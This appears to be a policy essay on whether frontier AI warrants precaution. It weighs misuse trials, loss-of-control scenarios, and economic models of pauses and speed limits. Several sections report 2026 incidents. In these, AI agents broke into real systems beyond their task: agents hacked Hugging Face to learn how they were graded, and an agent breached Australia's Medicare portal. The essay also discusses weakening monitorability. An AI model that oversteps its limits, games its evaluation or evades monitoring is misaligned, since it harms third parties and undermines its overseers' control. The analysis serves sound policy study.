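Models that anyone can download are catching up with the leading closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared the hacking skills of the two groups. It found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A government that orders a company to withdraw a model because it is too good at hacking may therefore gain only about half a year before anyone can download a similar one. Defenders could use that time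 to fix vulnerable software, but nobody could withdraw the downloadable model once it was released. The comparison covers only hacking, and the gap may differ for other dangerous skills.

A lasting loss of human control would be harder to reverse than either kind of release. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety group Apollo Research, takes 12 scenarios from earlier writing and plots them by how severe each would be and how long it would last. The scales are arbitrary, so the plot only ranks the scenarios. The paper also separates three degrees of lost control, named deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. This distinction is useful because people use "loss of control" both for an agent that ignores its instructions for an afternoon and for a system that nobody can ever stop.

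If people permanently lost control of a powerful system, the harm would be irreversible by definition. Evidence that this could happen, however, has to come from how models behave.

### Misuse

The claim that misuse of AI could cause global and irreversible harm is most plausible for biological weapons. A pathogen that spreads between people could kill in every country, whereas a hacker who steals data or shuts down a server harms particular organisations, which can often restore their systems.

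The largest public trial on this subject had a fairly reassuring result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6 percent), not a significant difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

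So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Its result is compatible with AI help cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, or raising it to 2.6 times that rate. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the comparison group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though they could not rule out a small negative effect.

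The trial also tested models from mid-2025. Participants struggled with one task partly because the models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn many novices into capable virologists in summer 2025, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. It did not test whether AI helps trained biologists.

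### Accidents

Grossman (2026) writes in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that AI has already contributed to deaths. He says the US military relied too heavily on AI when choosing targets in Iran and bombed an elementary school as a result, killing over 100 children. He also cites cases in which chatbots encouraged people to kill themselves. Grossman thinks that fear of an AI apocalypse distracts from such harms, which governments already have proven methods of addressing.

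These deaths are irreversible, but each accident harmed only the people affected by a particular user or chatbot. In scale, the harm is closer to that of a badly planned highway than to extinction. The deaths are a reason for rules about weapons, medicine and products for children, whether or not frontier AI is exempted from the presumption in favour of building.

Accidents with AI can affect more people at once than accidents with buildings. A faulty beam endangers one block of flats, whereas a fault in a popular model reaches all its users, wherever they live. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, which came out of an international meeting of safety researchers, reports that safety incidents now affect millions of users around the world. This is evidence of global reach, but we can infer little from it about catastrophe because the figure doesn't measure how badly those users were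 affected.

### Loss of control and the incidents of 2026

Some AI agents broke into real computer systems without permission in 2026. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) In the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a test gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

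Anthropic found four cases in which its Claude models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it real access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products.

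In a small number of UK AISI's own test runs, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. This time the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its work.

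In the Australian case, OpenAI had given an internal agent the ordinary task of researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On June 19 it tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way back in. The prime minister also said nobody believed the agent had accessed personal information, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported in September.

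The recorded damage was limited and repairable, and Services Australia, which runs the portal, could fix the weakness. On this evidence alone, the incidents did less lasting harm than the demolition of a neighbourhood for one urban highway.

They do show that the harm can fall far from the people who make the decision. Residents can usually see where a power line will run, and they can complain to their city or state. Australian officials had no say in a test at an American company and did not know that it had reached their portal.

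The incidents also show that some models will break into a real system to complete a narrow task. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the cases involving Claude on poor operational security, but also on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better security would have prevented the break-ins, but the models would still have had both faults.

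It is harder to judge how much this suggests about a lasting loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, thought that the behaviour included deception and the acquisition of resources without permission. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, it rated the incidents at Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic was more cautious about its first three cases. It called them isolated and noted that they were not a controlled comparison, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*.

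To escape control permanently, a system would have to keep running where its developer couldn't reach it and defeat every attempt to shut it down. None of these agents did anything like that, so the incidents are evidence for only the early steps of the scenario that Buterin and others fear. But the agents may have lacked the skill to go further, so the incidents are only weak evidence that the later steps are impossible.

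### What developers and testers can't yet measure

OpenAI took nearly two months to identify the Medicare breach, which it found while reviewing billions of earlier runs. It emailed Services Australia a month later, and the agency didn't notice the email until the next day. The Australian government went about twelve weeks without knowing about the breach.

Anthropic also had trouble finding out what its models had done. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model wrote and did, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. The search was thorough by ordinary standards, but it relied on a Claude model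 to judge the conduct of other Claude models.

These events had already happened, on computers that the companies controlled or had records from. Predicting what a stronger model will do is harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a UK AISI study, that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. They studied "monitorability", which is how likely overseers are to catch an agent doing something undesirable, and found that many of the properties that support it were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on the subject describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

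Tests of what models can do also have gaps. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial came from families that outperform experts on some written biology tests, yet they did not significantly help novices finish the work in a laboratory. A regulator relying on the written tests would have overestimated the danger, so poor understanding can lead to overestimates of AI's risks as well as underestimates.

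Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. They warn against the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. An official who concluded from the Medicare breach that rogue agents do only minor damage would make this mistake. Planners can map the outer limits of a dam's effects, but nobody can do the same for a model that a company has not yet trained.

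Many cybersecurity specialists would call this too generous to the companies. They blamed the 2026 incidents on a failure to take basic precautions, which is more carelessness than ignorance. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. If carelessness were the only danger, the ordinary approach to negligent builders would be enough, and frontier AI would need no exemption. But Kapoor and Narayanan add that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs further research.

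### Expert estimates and AI as normal technology

Some people close to the technology think it could kill everyone. The Anthropic researcher who resigned in September put the chance above 10 percent, according to Grossman, who doesn't share the fear. The median expert in the survey Jones cites put it at 5 percent. Company staff know the strongest models better than outsiders do, though people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take such jobs. These figures are better evidence that informed people take the danger seriously than of how large it is.

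The most developed alternative is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It compares AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, because researchers can invent a method quickly, but companies have to turn it into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work, before it has much effect. They expect people to remain in control of AI as a tool throughout.

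This directly challenges step 2, because if AI's effects spread slowly, society has time to notice and correct harms, as it did with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. That warning concerns the asymmetry premise, because it is about the damage precaution could do.

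Their view conflicts with the experts' estimates less than it appears to, because they describe what they think is the median outcome and don't give probabilities. Someone could agree with them about the median and still think there was a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. They are more sceptical than that, though, because they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

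Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, who wrote *Abundance*, have both taken an interest in the argument. Klein interviewed Narayanan in October 2026 for *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show on whether AI is an "alien mind" or something more familiar. Thompson had discussed the essay in May, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Kapoor and Narayanan report that he agreed with them about the economy, where growth had been average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment was rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate. But they say he also thought that AI's dangers emerge in ways its developers don't foresee, and that this could justify stopping companies from selling some products. Thompson, one of the best-known advocates of building, has therefore come close to accepting step 2.

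In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. They argue that the danger from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning stronger defences in the rest of society, so that safety doesn't depend on keeping models away from dangerous people.

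### Whether progress in 2026 changes the picture

Fast progress in model capabilities would not by itself refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they expect it to continue and their prediction is about how long society takes to change. Evidence on that is mixed. *Singapore Consensus 2026* reports that revenue from frontier models grew by over 400 percent in a year. That is rapid adoption, but a limited number of heavy users could account for much of the growth, and Thompson saw little sign of upheaval in the wider economy.

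Slow adoption is not always careful, either. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), on which Kapoor was also lead author, set out what both sides of the debate expected. It predicted that rare errors would keep AI unsuitable for uses that demand high reliability until at least 2029. If Grossman is right about the school in Iran, the US military has already put AI to such a use.

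The events of 2026 changed Kapoor and Narayanan's minds about safety. In September they wrote that they had paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing models, compared with the risks of widespread use. They also wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as hacking. These concessions are significant for the exemption argument. A model that does harm while its developer is still testing it has not gone through any of the slow stages that were supposed to give society time to adapt.

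Kapoor and Narayanan also think events supported their view that dangerous behaviour would appear gradually. The agents misbehaved in public while they were still far from able to do serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. The reaction was fierce, so society was warned early. This is a good argument, and UK AISI's pause and new security measures are an example of the correction they have in mind. But an early warning is useful only if someone notices it, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach weeks later. Taylor and colleagues think such behaviour is becoming harder to catch.

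Recursive self-improvement could invalidate the normal-technology framework. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the main reply to that framework, the AI Futures Project expects self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce models so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer apply. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, but that no single achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

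The best evidence against an imminent discontinuity is that AI has improved unevenly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, write that it has advanced rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check but is falling further behind on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. But they tested only particular models, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve. If a later model passes, Narayanan's condition for abandoning the framework could be close to being met.

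### The strongest version of the premise

Step 2 would be false if it meant that frontier AI has already done irreversible global harm. The known break-ins were repairable, the deaths Grossman describes were local, and the one large biology trial found no significant effect.

The evidence supports the more careful claim that nobody can yet set a credible limit on the harm a much stronger model could do, and that some of the ways it could do great harm would leave nobody able to reverse it. The claim that the risks are poorly understood has the best support, because the people who build and test the models make it themselves, and it fits how long they took to find the 2026 incidents. There is also good evidence that the risks are global, since a hosted model has users everywhere and a model being tested by one company can break into a government system on another continent.

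Of the three properties, irreversibility has the weakest direct support. Developers can't recall published weights, but whether that matters depends on what the model can do. The case for a lasting loss of control combines observed behaviour, such as models breaking into systems to complete a task, with a forecast that more capable models will be better at this and harder to catch. Someone can reasonably doubt the forecast, but to restore the presumption in favour of building, they also need some reason to think the harm is bounded.

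Kapoor and Narayanan suggest the most promising limit on AI's harm: better control of agents and a more resilient society would contain whatever goes wrong. But they also write that companies have neglected control and that resilience is the most neglected defence. Even on their view, then, the limit depends partly on protections that nobody has built yet, whereas a dam's reservoir can flood only so much land whether or not anyone prepares for it.

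## What delay makes irreversible, and what only deployment teaches

Slowing frontier AI down gives people time to build better defences, but it also causes irreversible losses. Bostrom answers the warning that building superintelligence would kill everyone by pointing out that everyone will die without it too. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day. If AI would eventually cure what kills them, some people will die only because it came too late.

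These deaths are irreversible in both of Sunstein's senses, since the dead make no more choices and nobody can replace them. The exemption argument therefore fails if it assumes that only building risks permanent harm.

Delay may cause deaths that cannot be undone, but officials who learn that a pause was a mistake can lift it and stop the losses from growing. Nobody could reverse an extinction caused by building. Delay therefore keeps more choices open than building does, but only if someone ends it when the evidence changes.

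How many people die because of a delay depends partly on medicine. Bostrom imagines that doctors become confident of cutting age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. A 50-year wait would then carry about the same risk of dying as a wait of less than 10 years does now. A legislature that imposes a pause decides for everyone, but Bostrom expects the oldest and sickest people to have the most to gain from an early launch, and the young and comfortable to have less to lose by waiting.

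He doubts that AI systems just short of full human ability would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through trials and then reach patients around the world. If so, a year's pause today would cause few deaths this year. It would delay the cures, and the victims would be the people who died in the last year before the cures arrived.

### Rules that outlast their reasons

Repealing a rule doesn't recover the work that people would have done in the meantime. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo of medical implants, where patenting fell by 35 percent after companies seemed likely to become liable for more of the harm their products did. The prospect of a rule was enough to change what companies did, though fewer patents don't necessarily mean fewer good treatments.

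The earlier worked example shows why a rule's length matters. Building at once was worth 40, while waiting a year left a 90 percent chance of gaining 90 instead of 100. Suppose each further year reduces the gain by another 10, and the builder learns the whole truth in the first year but the law forbids building for *n* years. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × (100 − 10*n*), which is 81 if the law lasts one year, 45 if it lasts five, and 36 if it lasts six. A pause that nobody repeals for six years can therefore be worse than building at once, even if the builder learns everything the pause's supporters hoped. Critics of nuclear regulation think something like this happened to reactors.

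Going ahead can also have lasting effects. Gans warns that by the time a harm appears, developers may have built so much on one kind of AI that switching to a safer design is difficult or impossible. He suggests paying for research into alternative designs early, even if one design dominates the market.

### Safety through use

Matthew Barnett, who counts deaths from disease as a harm of delay, also argues that a pause would teach people very little. In his account, aircraft, cars, electrical systems, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them at scale, recorded what went wrong and fixed the next version. Abstract thinking about the dangers and narrow laboratory experiments achieved much less. He believes AI is following the same course, since over several years of use language models have become better at doing what users want and follow safety guidelines more reliably.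 A halt, he argues, would interrupt the process that makes the technology safe.

Barnett would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one. Both answers fit the earlier arithmetic, in which a year's delay had to cut the risk by about 0.73 points to break even, and a decade's would have to cut it by about seven. He opposes a pause because he thinks extinction is very unlikely and waiting would hardly reduce the risk.

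Some effects of a technology appear only once people use it. Gans notes that testing before release works well for products such as drugs and building materials, which behave the same way outside the laboratory, but badly when the effect depends on how people respond. AI tools, for example, might demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but might eventually give each student a personal tutor. A short trial could detect the first effect and miss the second. A social media algorithm could also look harmless in a test but change how people behave once everybody uses it.

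But all of Barnett's examples are technologies whose early failures left people able to learn from them. A plane crash kills the people on board, but investigators can still examine the wreckage and engineers can change other aircraft. If the first serious failure of a very powerful AI system left nobody in control of it, people could not correct the fault in a later version.

The failures of 2026 were survivable, and people learned from them, which supports Barnett. But the models involved were all too weak to cause an unrecoverable failure, so we can't tell from them how much warning people would get before the first model that could cause one.

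### Waiting, building and starting small

In the worked example, waiting a year is worth 31 + 50*q*, where *q* is the probability that the wait reveals the truth, so waiting beats building at once when *q* is above 0.18. Barnett in effect thinks *q* is close to zero for AI, in which case the builder shouldn't wait.

A third option is to start small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, compares full deployment, a limited pilot and waiting. A company can learn things about its own organisation from a pilot that it can't learn by waiting, and it can still decide against full deployment.

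Suppose the builder completes a tenth of the project now, as a pilot, and the rest a year later. A good project brings 10 immediately and 81 later, for a total of 91. A bad one loses 50 in the pilot. With probability *r*, the builder learns from the pilot that the project is bad and stops. Otherwise the builder finishes it and loses the full 500.

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Build everything now | 40 |
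| Wait a year | 31 + 50*q* |
| Run a pilot, where a failure does a tenth of the damage | 31.9 + 45*r* |
| Run a pilot, where any failure does all the damage | 31.9 |

If Barnett is right that people learn a great deal from using a technology and little from waiting, *r* is close to 1 and *q* is close to 0. The pilot is then worth about 77, nearly twice as much as building everything at once. So the history of aircraft and anaesthesia supports starting small more than it supports going as fast as possible.

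The last row shows why early failures have to be survivable. If even a small version of the project can do all the damage, anything the pilot teaches comes too late to prevent it. Waiting is then better than the pilot if *q* is above about 0.02, and better than building everything if *q* is above 0.18.

### If time reveals the danger

Economists have modelled these choices for whole economies, and their results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back, and the damage grows as the technology improves.

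Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. A sector should switch when its immediate gain is greater than

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × *K*.

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector would then be stuck. *K* is the present value of everything a stuck sector would lose. The case for delay in this model depends entirely on irreversibility, because if every sector could always switch back, *η* would be zero and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it became more productive.

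In their numerical example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. The damage would be one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

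Most of this adoption comes late. According to their formula, no sector should switch for about the first 18 years, half should have switched by about year 35, and the other half should switch in the following eight years.

Their most surprising result is that full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, if the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year. Faster improvement makes a disaster more damaging. It also makes the distant future more valuable, so losing a few early years matters less. The result holds only if the damage is larger than what the technology produces, and faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner if the damage is smaller.

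These numbers are a poor guide to how long a pause on frontier AI should last. The two technologies start out equally good in the example, so waiting gives up almost no benefit at first. The new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so the model concerns the use of AI, and we can't use it to decide whether companies should slow down training. Society also learns about the danger even if no sector has adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose that assumption for simplicity, and they acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, or might increase the risk.

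### If only use reveals the danger

Gans's two-period model reverses the assumption about learning. People find out whether AI is harmful by using it, and the more they use it, the more likely they are to find out. Gans compared this with "lab learning", which happens at a fixed rate regardless of use.

For example, suppose that in each period AI in full use brings a benefit of 10 and, if it is harmful, does damage of 40. Without learning, society should use it only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. The table shows how much society should use AI in the first period if the chance of harm is slightly below or slightly above 25 percent. It ignores discounting and assumes that a laboratory has a 50 percent chance of detecting the harm.

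| How people learn | Can they scale AI back? | Use if the chance of harm is 20% | Use if it is 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either way | Full | None |
| By using AI | Yes | Full | Full |
| By using AI | No | 67% | 43% |
| In the laboratory | Yes | Full | None |
| In the laboratory | No | None | None |

When people learn through use and can scale AI back, even a pessimist should use it fully. At a 28 percent chance of harm, society expects to lose 1.2 in the first period. It then stops if the technology is harmful and continues if it isn't, for an expected gain of 7.2. When people can't scale AI back, optimists should use less of it and pessimists should use some. The last row combines laboratory learning with irreversible use, as Acemoglu and Lensman do, and is the only row in which an optimist should wait altogether.

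Gans was mainly considering harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his argument against waiting is strong for these. It is weaker for human extinction, because his model always has a second period in which people can use what they learned. His advice is also more cautious than the second row of the table suggests. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) says that new technologies often have consequences that are hard to reverse, and that AI probably will too. He recommends more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, rather than a pause.

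A developer may learn a lot from a small release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that first gives a system to a limited group. They assume that the developer learns the most from the first users. In one version of their formula, releasing the system to a quarter of the users needed for certainty gives an even chance of revealing the risks. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example. But in their model, a test has value only if the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. A developer can realistically do that with a hosted system, but not after publishing its weights.

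### A limit on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that chooses in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. More of the technology is better if it is good for society and worse if it is bad. Both scaling up (learning by doing) and letting time pass (learning by waiting) can provide evidence about which it is, and some side effects appear only after enough of both.

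In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator wants to control a firm but doesn't know exactly what the firm knows or wants. They assume that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing than society to take risks, because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gain. The regulator can use taxes, subsidies, bans or any mixture of them.

They recommend an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, then caps the firm at that path. The firm can do as it likes below the cap and pays no tax. The regulator moves the cap as evidence arrives. The limit amounts to a pause if the regulator's own best course is to stand still for a while, and hardly restricts anyone if its best course is to go fast.

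They prove that no other rule has a better worst case than the speed limit, whatever the firm knows and however keen on risk it is. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than choosing the path itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The speed limit always does at least this well, because a firm that goes right up to the cap follows the path the regulator would have chosen, and any reason good enough to make a firm stay below the cap is also good enough for society.

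Suppose society would gain 10 from the next step if the technology is good and lose 40 if it is bad. Society should stop if the chance of the bad case is above 20 percent. The firm would also gain 10 but would bear only 10 of the loss, so it stops only if the chance is above 50 percent. So whenever the firm stops early, society would have wanted it to. The full proof also covers a firm that holds back because it expects to learn more. A tax would make the firm more cautious, but it could also hold back a firm that had no bad news.

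Their second result concerns whether the regulator would stick to its rule. Some other rules have an equally good worst case, such as the same cap plus a subsidy that rises as the firm scales up. But once the firm had scaled partway, the regulator would want to cancel the rest of the subsidy, because a firm with bad news would then stop sooner. The subsidy scheme therefore works as announced only if the regulator binds itself in advance. With the speed limit alone, the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another rule would be at least as good against every possible firm and better against some. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only rule with the best worst case that passes this test.

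This partly answers the fear that rules will stay in place after the reasons for them have gone, because the cap should rise when the evidence is good. But the regulator in the model cares only about society's welfare. A real agency might keep the cap low to avoid blame, and the guarantee would then fail. It would also fail if the firm were more cautious than society, perhaps because it feared lawsuits, since the firm might then hold back a technology that would make people better off.

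The result also depends on the assumption that nobody can scale the technology back. If people could easily undo a mistake, they would have much less to gain from going slowly. Learning by doing helps in the model because a firm can stop after a small increase brings bad news. If the first bad news were a catastrophe, only learning by waiting would help.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not done significant harm and scaling them up taught people a great deal. They don't say how fast AI should go. Their judgement of the letter dates from June 2, 2026, seventeen days before an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal. The breach did little damage, so it doesn't refute them, but evidence of this kind should affect where a regulator sets the cap.

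### What a pause in training could teach

Barnett's argument is strongest against a pause that takes AI out of use. A pause on training stronger models would leave existing ones running, so people would keep learning from their failures. Companies also learn more about existing models over time, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did when they found incidents by reviewing old records. So *q* is above zero for frontier AI, at least for the faults of current models.

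It is less clear how much this would teach anyone about stronger models. Bostrom prefers a pause just before release because, until developers have built the system, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it is built, he expects safety research to advance fastest for only weeks or months, stay fast for about a year, and then return to roughly its original pace for several years. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

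His plan works only if building the system is much safer than releasing it. The incidents of 2026 count against this, since several happened while companies were still testing their models. A developer who pauses after building a dangerous system has already taken part of the risk.

Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of running a model from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. A pause in training removes the danger of advancing while it lasts, but not the danger of running existing models, so the pause's value depends on how productive safety research is.

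In his main scenario, the strongest model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a limit of roughly 1 percent a month allows. A company that put all its computing power into safety research would need about 17 months to close that gap, or about 34 months if the research were half as productive. The company has only 30 months for all of development before a rival might catch up, so it would have to either exceed the limit or miss the deadline.

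A year spent on safety first may set a company back less than it seems. Gan assumes that the computing power available to a company doubles every six months. After a year it has four times as much, so it can follow its original research path, a year behind, with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest for safety or for customers. Starting early on safety is not always best, though, because safety research may be more productive once there are stronger models to study. Waiting leaves the models built in the meantime less well protected.

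These figures assume the same 75 percent chance of catastrophe as his model of three racing companies, and they would change with less pessimistic assumptions. The larger difficulty is that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so supporters of a pause have to assume that the reduction is substantial and Barnett has to assume that it isn't.

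## The objection that the argument proves too much, and conditions that would limit it

Nobody has measured how much we would learn from a pause, so some people base the case for restricting AI on the size of the possible loss alone. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They write that experts disagree about the size of the risk but generally agree that it is above zero, and that with so much at stake, a lack of scientific certainty can't excuse doing nothing.

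Critics reply that an argument like this proves too much, because it would also establish conclusions its defenders reject. If society should hold back any activity that might cause an irreversible disaster for everyone, it should hold back almost everything new. Someone can describe such a disaster for almost any new technology, and nobody can rule it out.

People can easily imagine a catastrophe from almost any new technology. A gene-edited crop, for example, might conceivably ruin the world's food supply in a way that no field trial would reveal. If that possibility were enough to exempt a technology from the presumption in favour of building, the exemption would also cover reactors and vaccines, which nobody who wants more reactors and better vaccines can accept. Supporters of the exemption therefore have to explain why a disaster that nobody can rule out is a reason to hold back frontier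 AI but not the crop.

Druzin and colleagues offer some evidence of the risk from AI, citing a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But their legal argument requires only a risk above zero and a very large loss, and the crop could meet both conditions too.

The objection also applies to the more modest claim that frontier AI should lose the build-first presumption and then be judged on the evidence. The presumption matters most for new technologies, because builders of old ones can point to a record. If an imagined disaster were enough to remove the presumption, it would hardly ever apply where builders need it.

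The objection has logical, historical and political versions. The logical version is that nobody can define an exception that covers frontier AI and excludes nearly everything else. The historical version is that people have raised many alarms of this form and most were false. The political version is that even if someone can define a narrow exception, people who want to block things will stretch it.

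### A principle that forbids everything

Before Sunstein proposed his own principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm, he criticised a more demanding version of the precautionary principle in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). This strong version requires governments to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the rules are expensive. He thought it gives no guidance, because it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". He did not object to weak versions, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration's statement that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

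One of Sunstein's examples was the American limit on arsenic in drinking water. Keeping the old limit might cause more than 100 deaths a year in the worst case. A stricter one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But poorer people tend to be less healthy, and by one estimate every $7 million of regulatory costs leads to one extra death, so the stricter limit could cause nearly 30 deaths. It might also push people towards private wells, which contain more arsenic. Sunstein argued that strong precaution forbids both limits because each of these estimates describes a possible risk, though he didn't endorse any of them.

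For frontier AI, strong precaution likewise forbids both training stronger models, because people might lose control of them, and pausing, because people might die of diseases that AI would have cured.

Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* explains why people think the principle is workable anyway. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to look at one risk at a time and to believe that nature is benign. Someone with these habits will notice the people an AI system might kill and overlook the people who die of cancer during a pause.

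Defenders of precaution think Sunstein attacked a weak version of their position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes the strong version as a straw man, since most formulations cover only severe dangers, and the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This is a fair defence of the exemption argument, which concerns only irreversible catastrophes. But the argument still leads to paralysis if a precaution might itself cause a catastrophe. Sunstein accepted that a sensible principle could give careful attention to low-probability catastrophes, provided officials also weighed the risks of taking precautions.

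### False alarms and Barnett's challenge

The best-known count of false alarms appears at first to support precaution. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that various writers had called overreactions. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and scientists were later at least 67 percent confident that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and the rules on saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and scientists had not settled another third.

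The count excludes alarms that governments ignored, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That makes sense for a study of overregulation, but the historical version of the objection is about how often alarms are wrong, whether or not officials act on them. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objected that the researchers had labelled many uncertain risks as real, in some cases by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. Even without his criticism, four false alarms is a minimum. If every unsettled case proved harmless, the number would rise to about 33, more than a third of the list.

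Precaution can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false, which is why people keep smoke detectors that mostly react to burnt toast. Suppose one alarm in 20 is right, and a precaution prevents the whole loss when it is. Acting on every alarm is then worthwhile if the loss is more than 19 times what society gives up for each false one. But if only one alarm in a million is right, the loss has to be about a million times larger than what society gives up for a false alarm. Nobody knows what share of warnings of human extinction are right, since the record contains only disasters that humanity survived.

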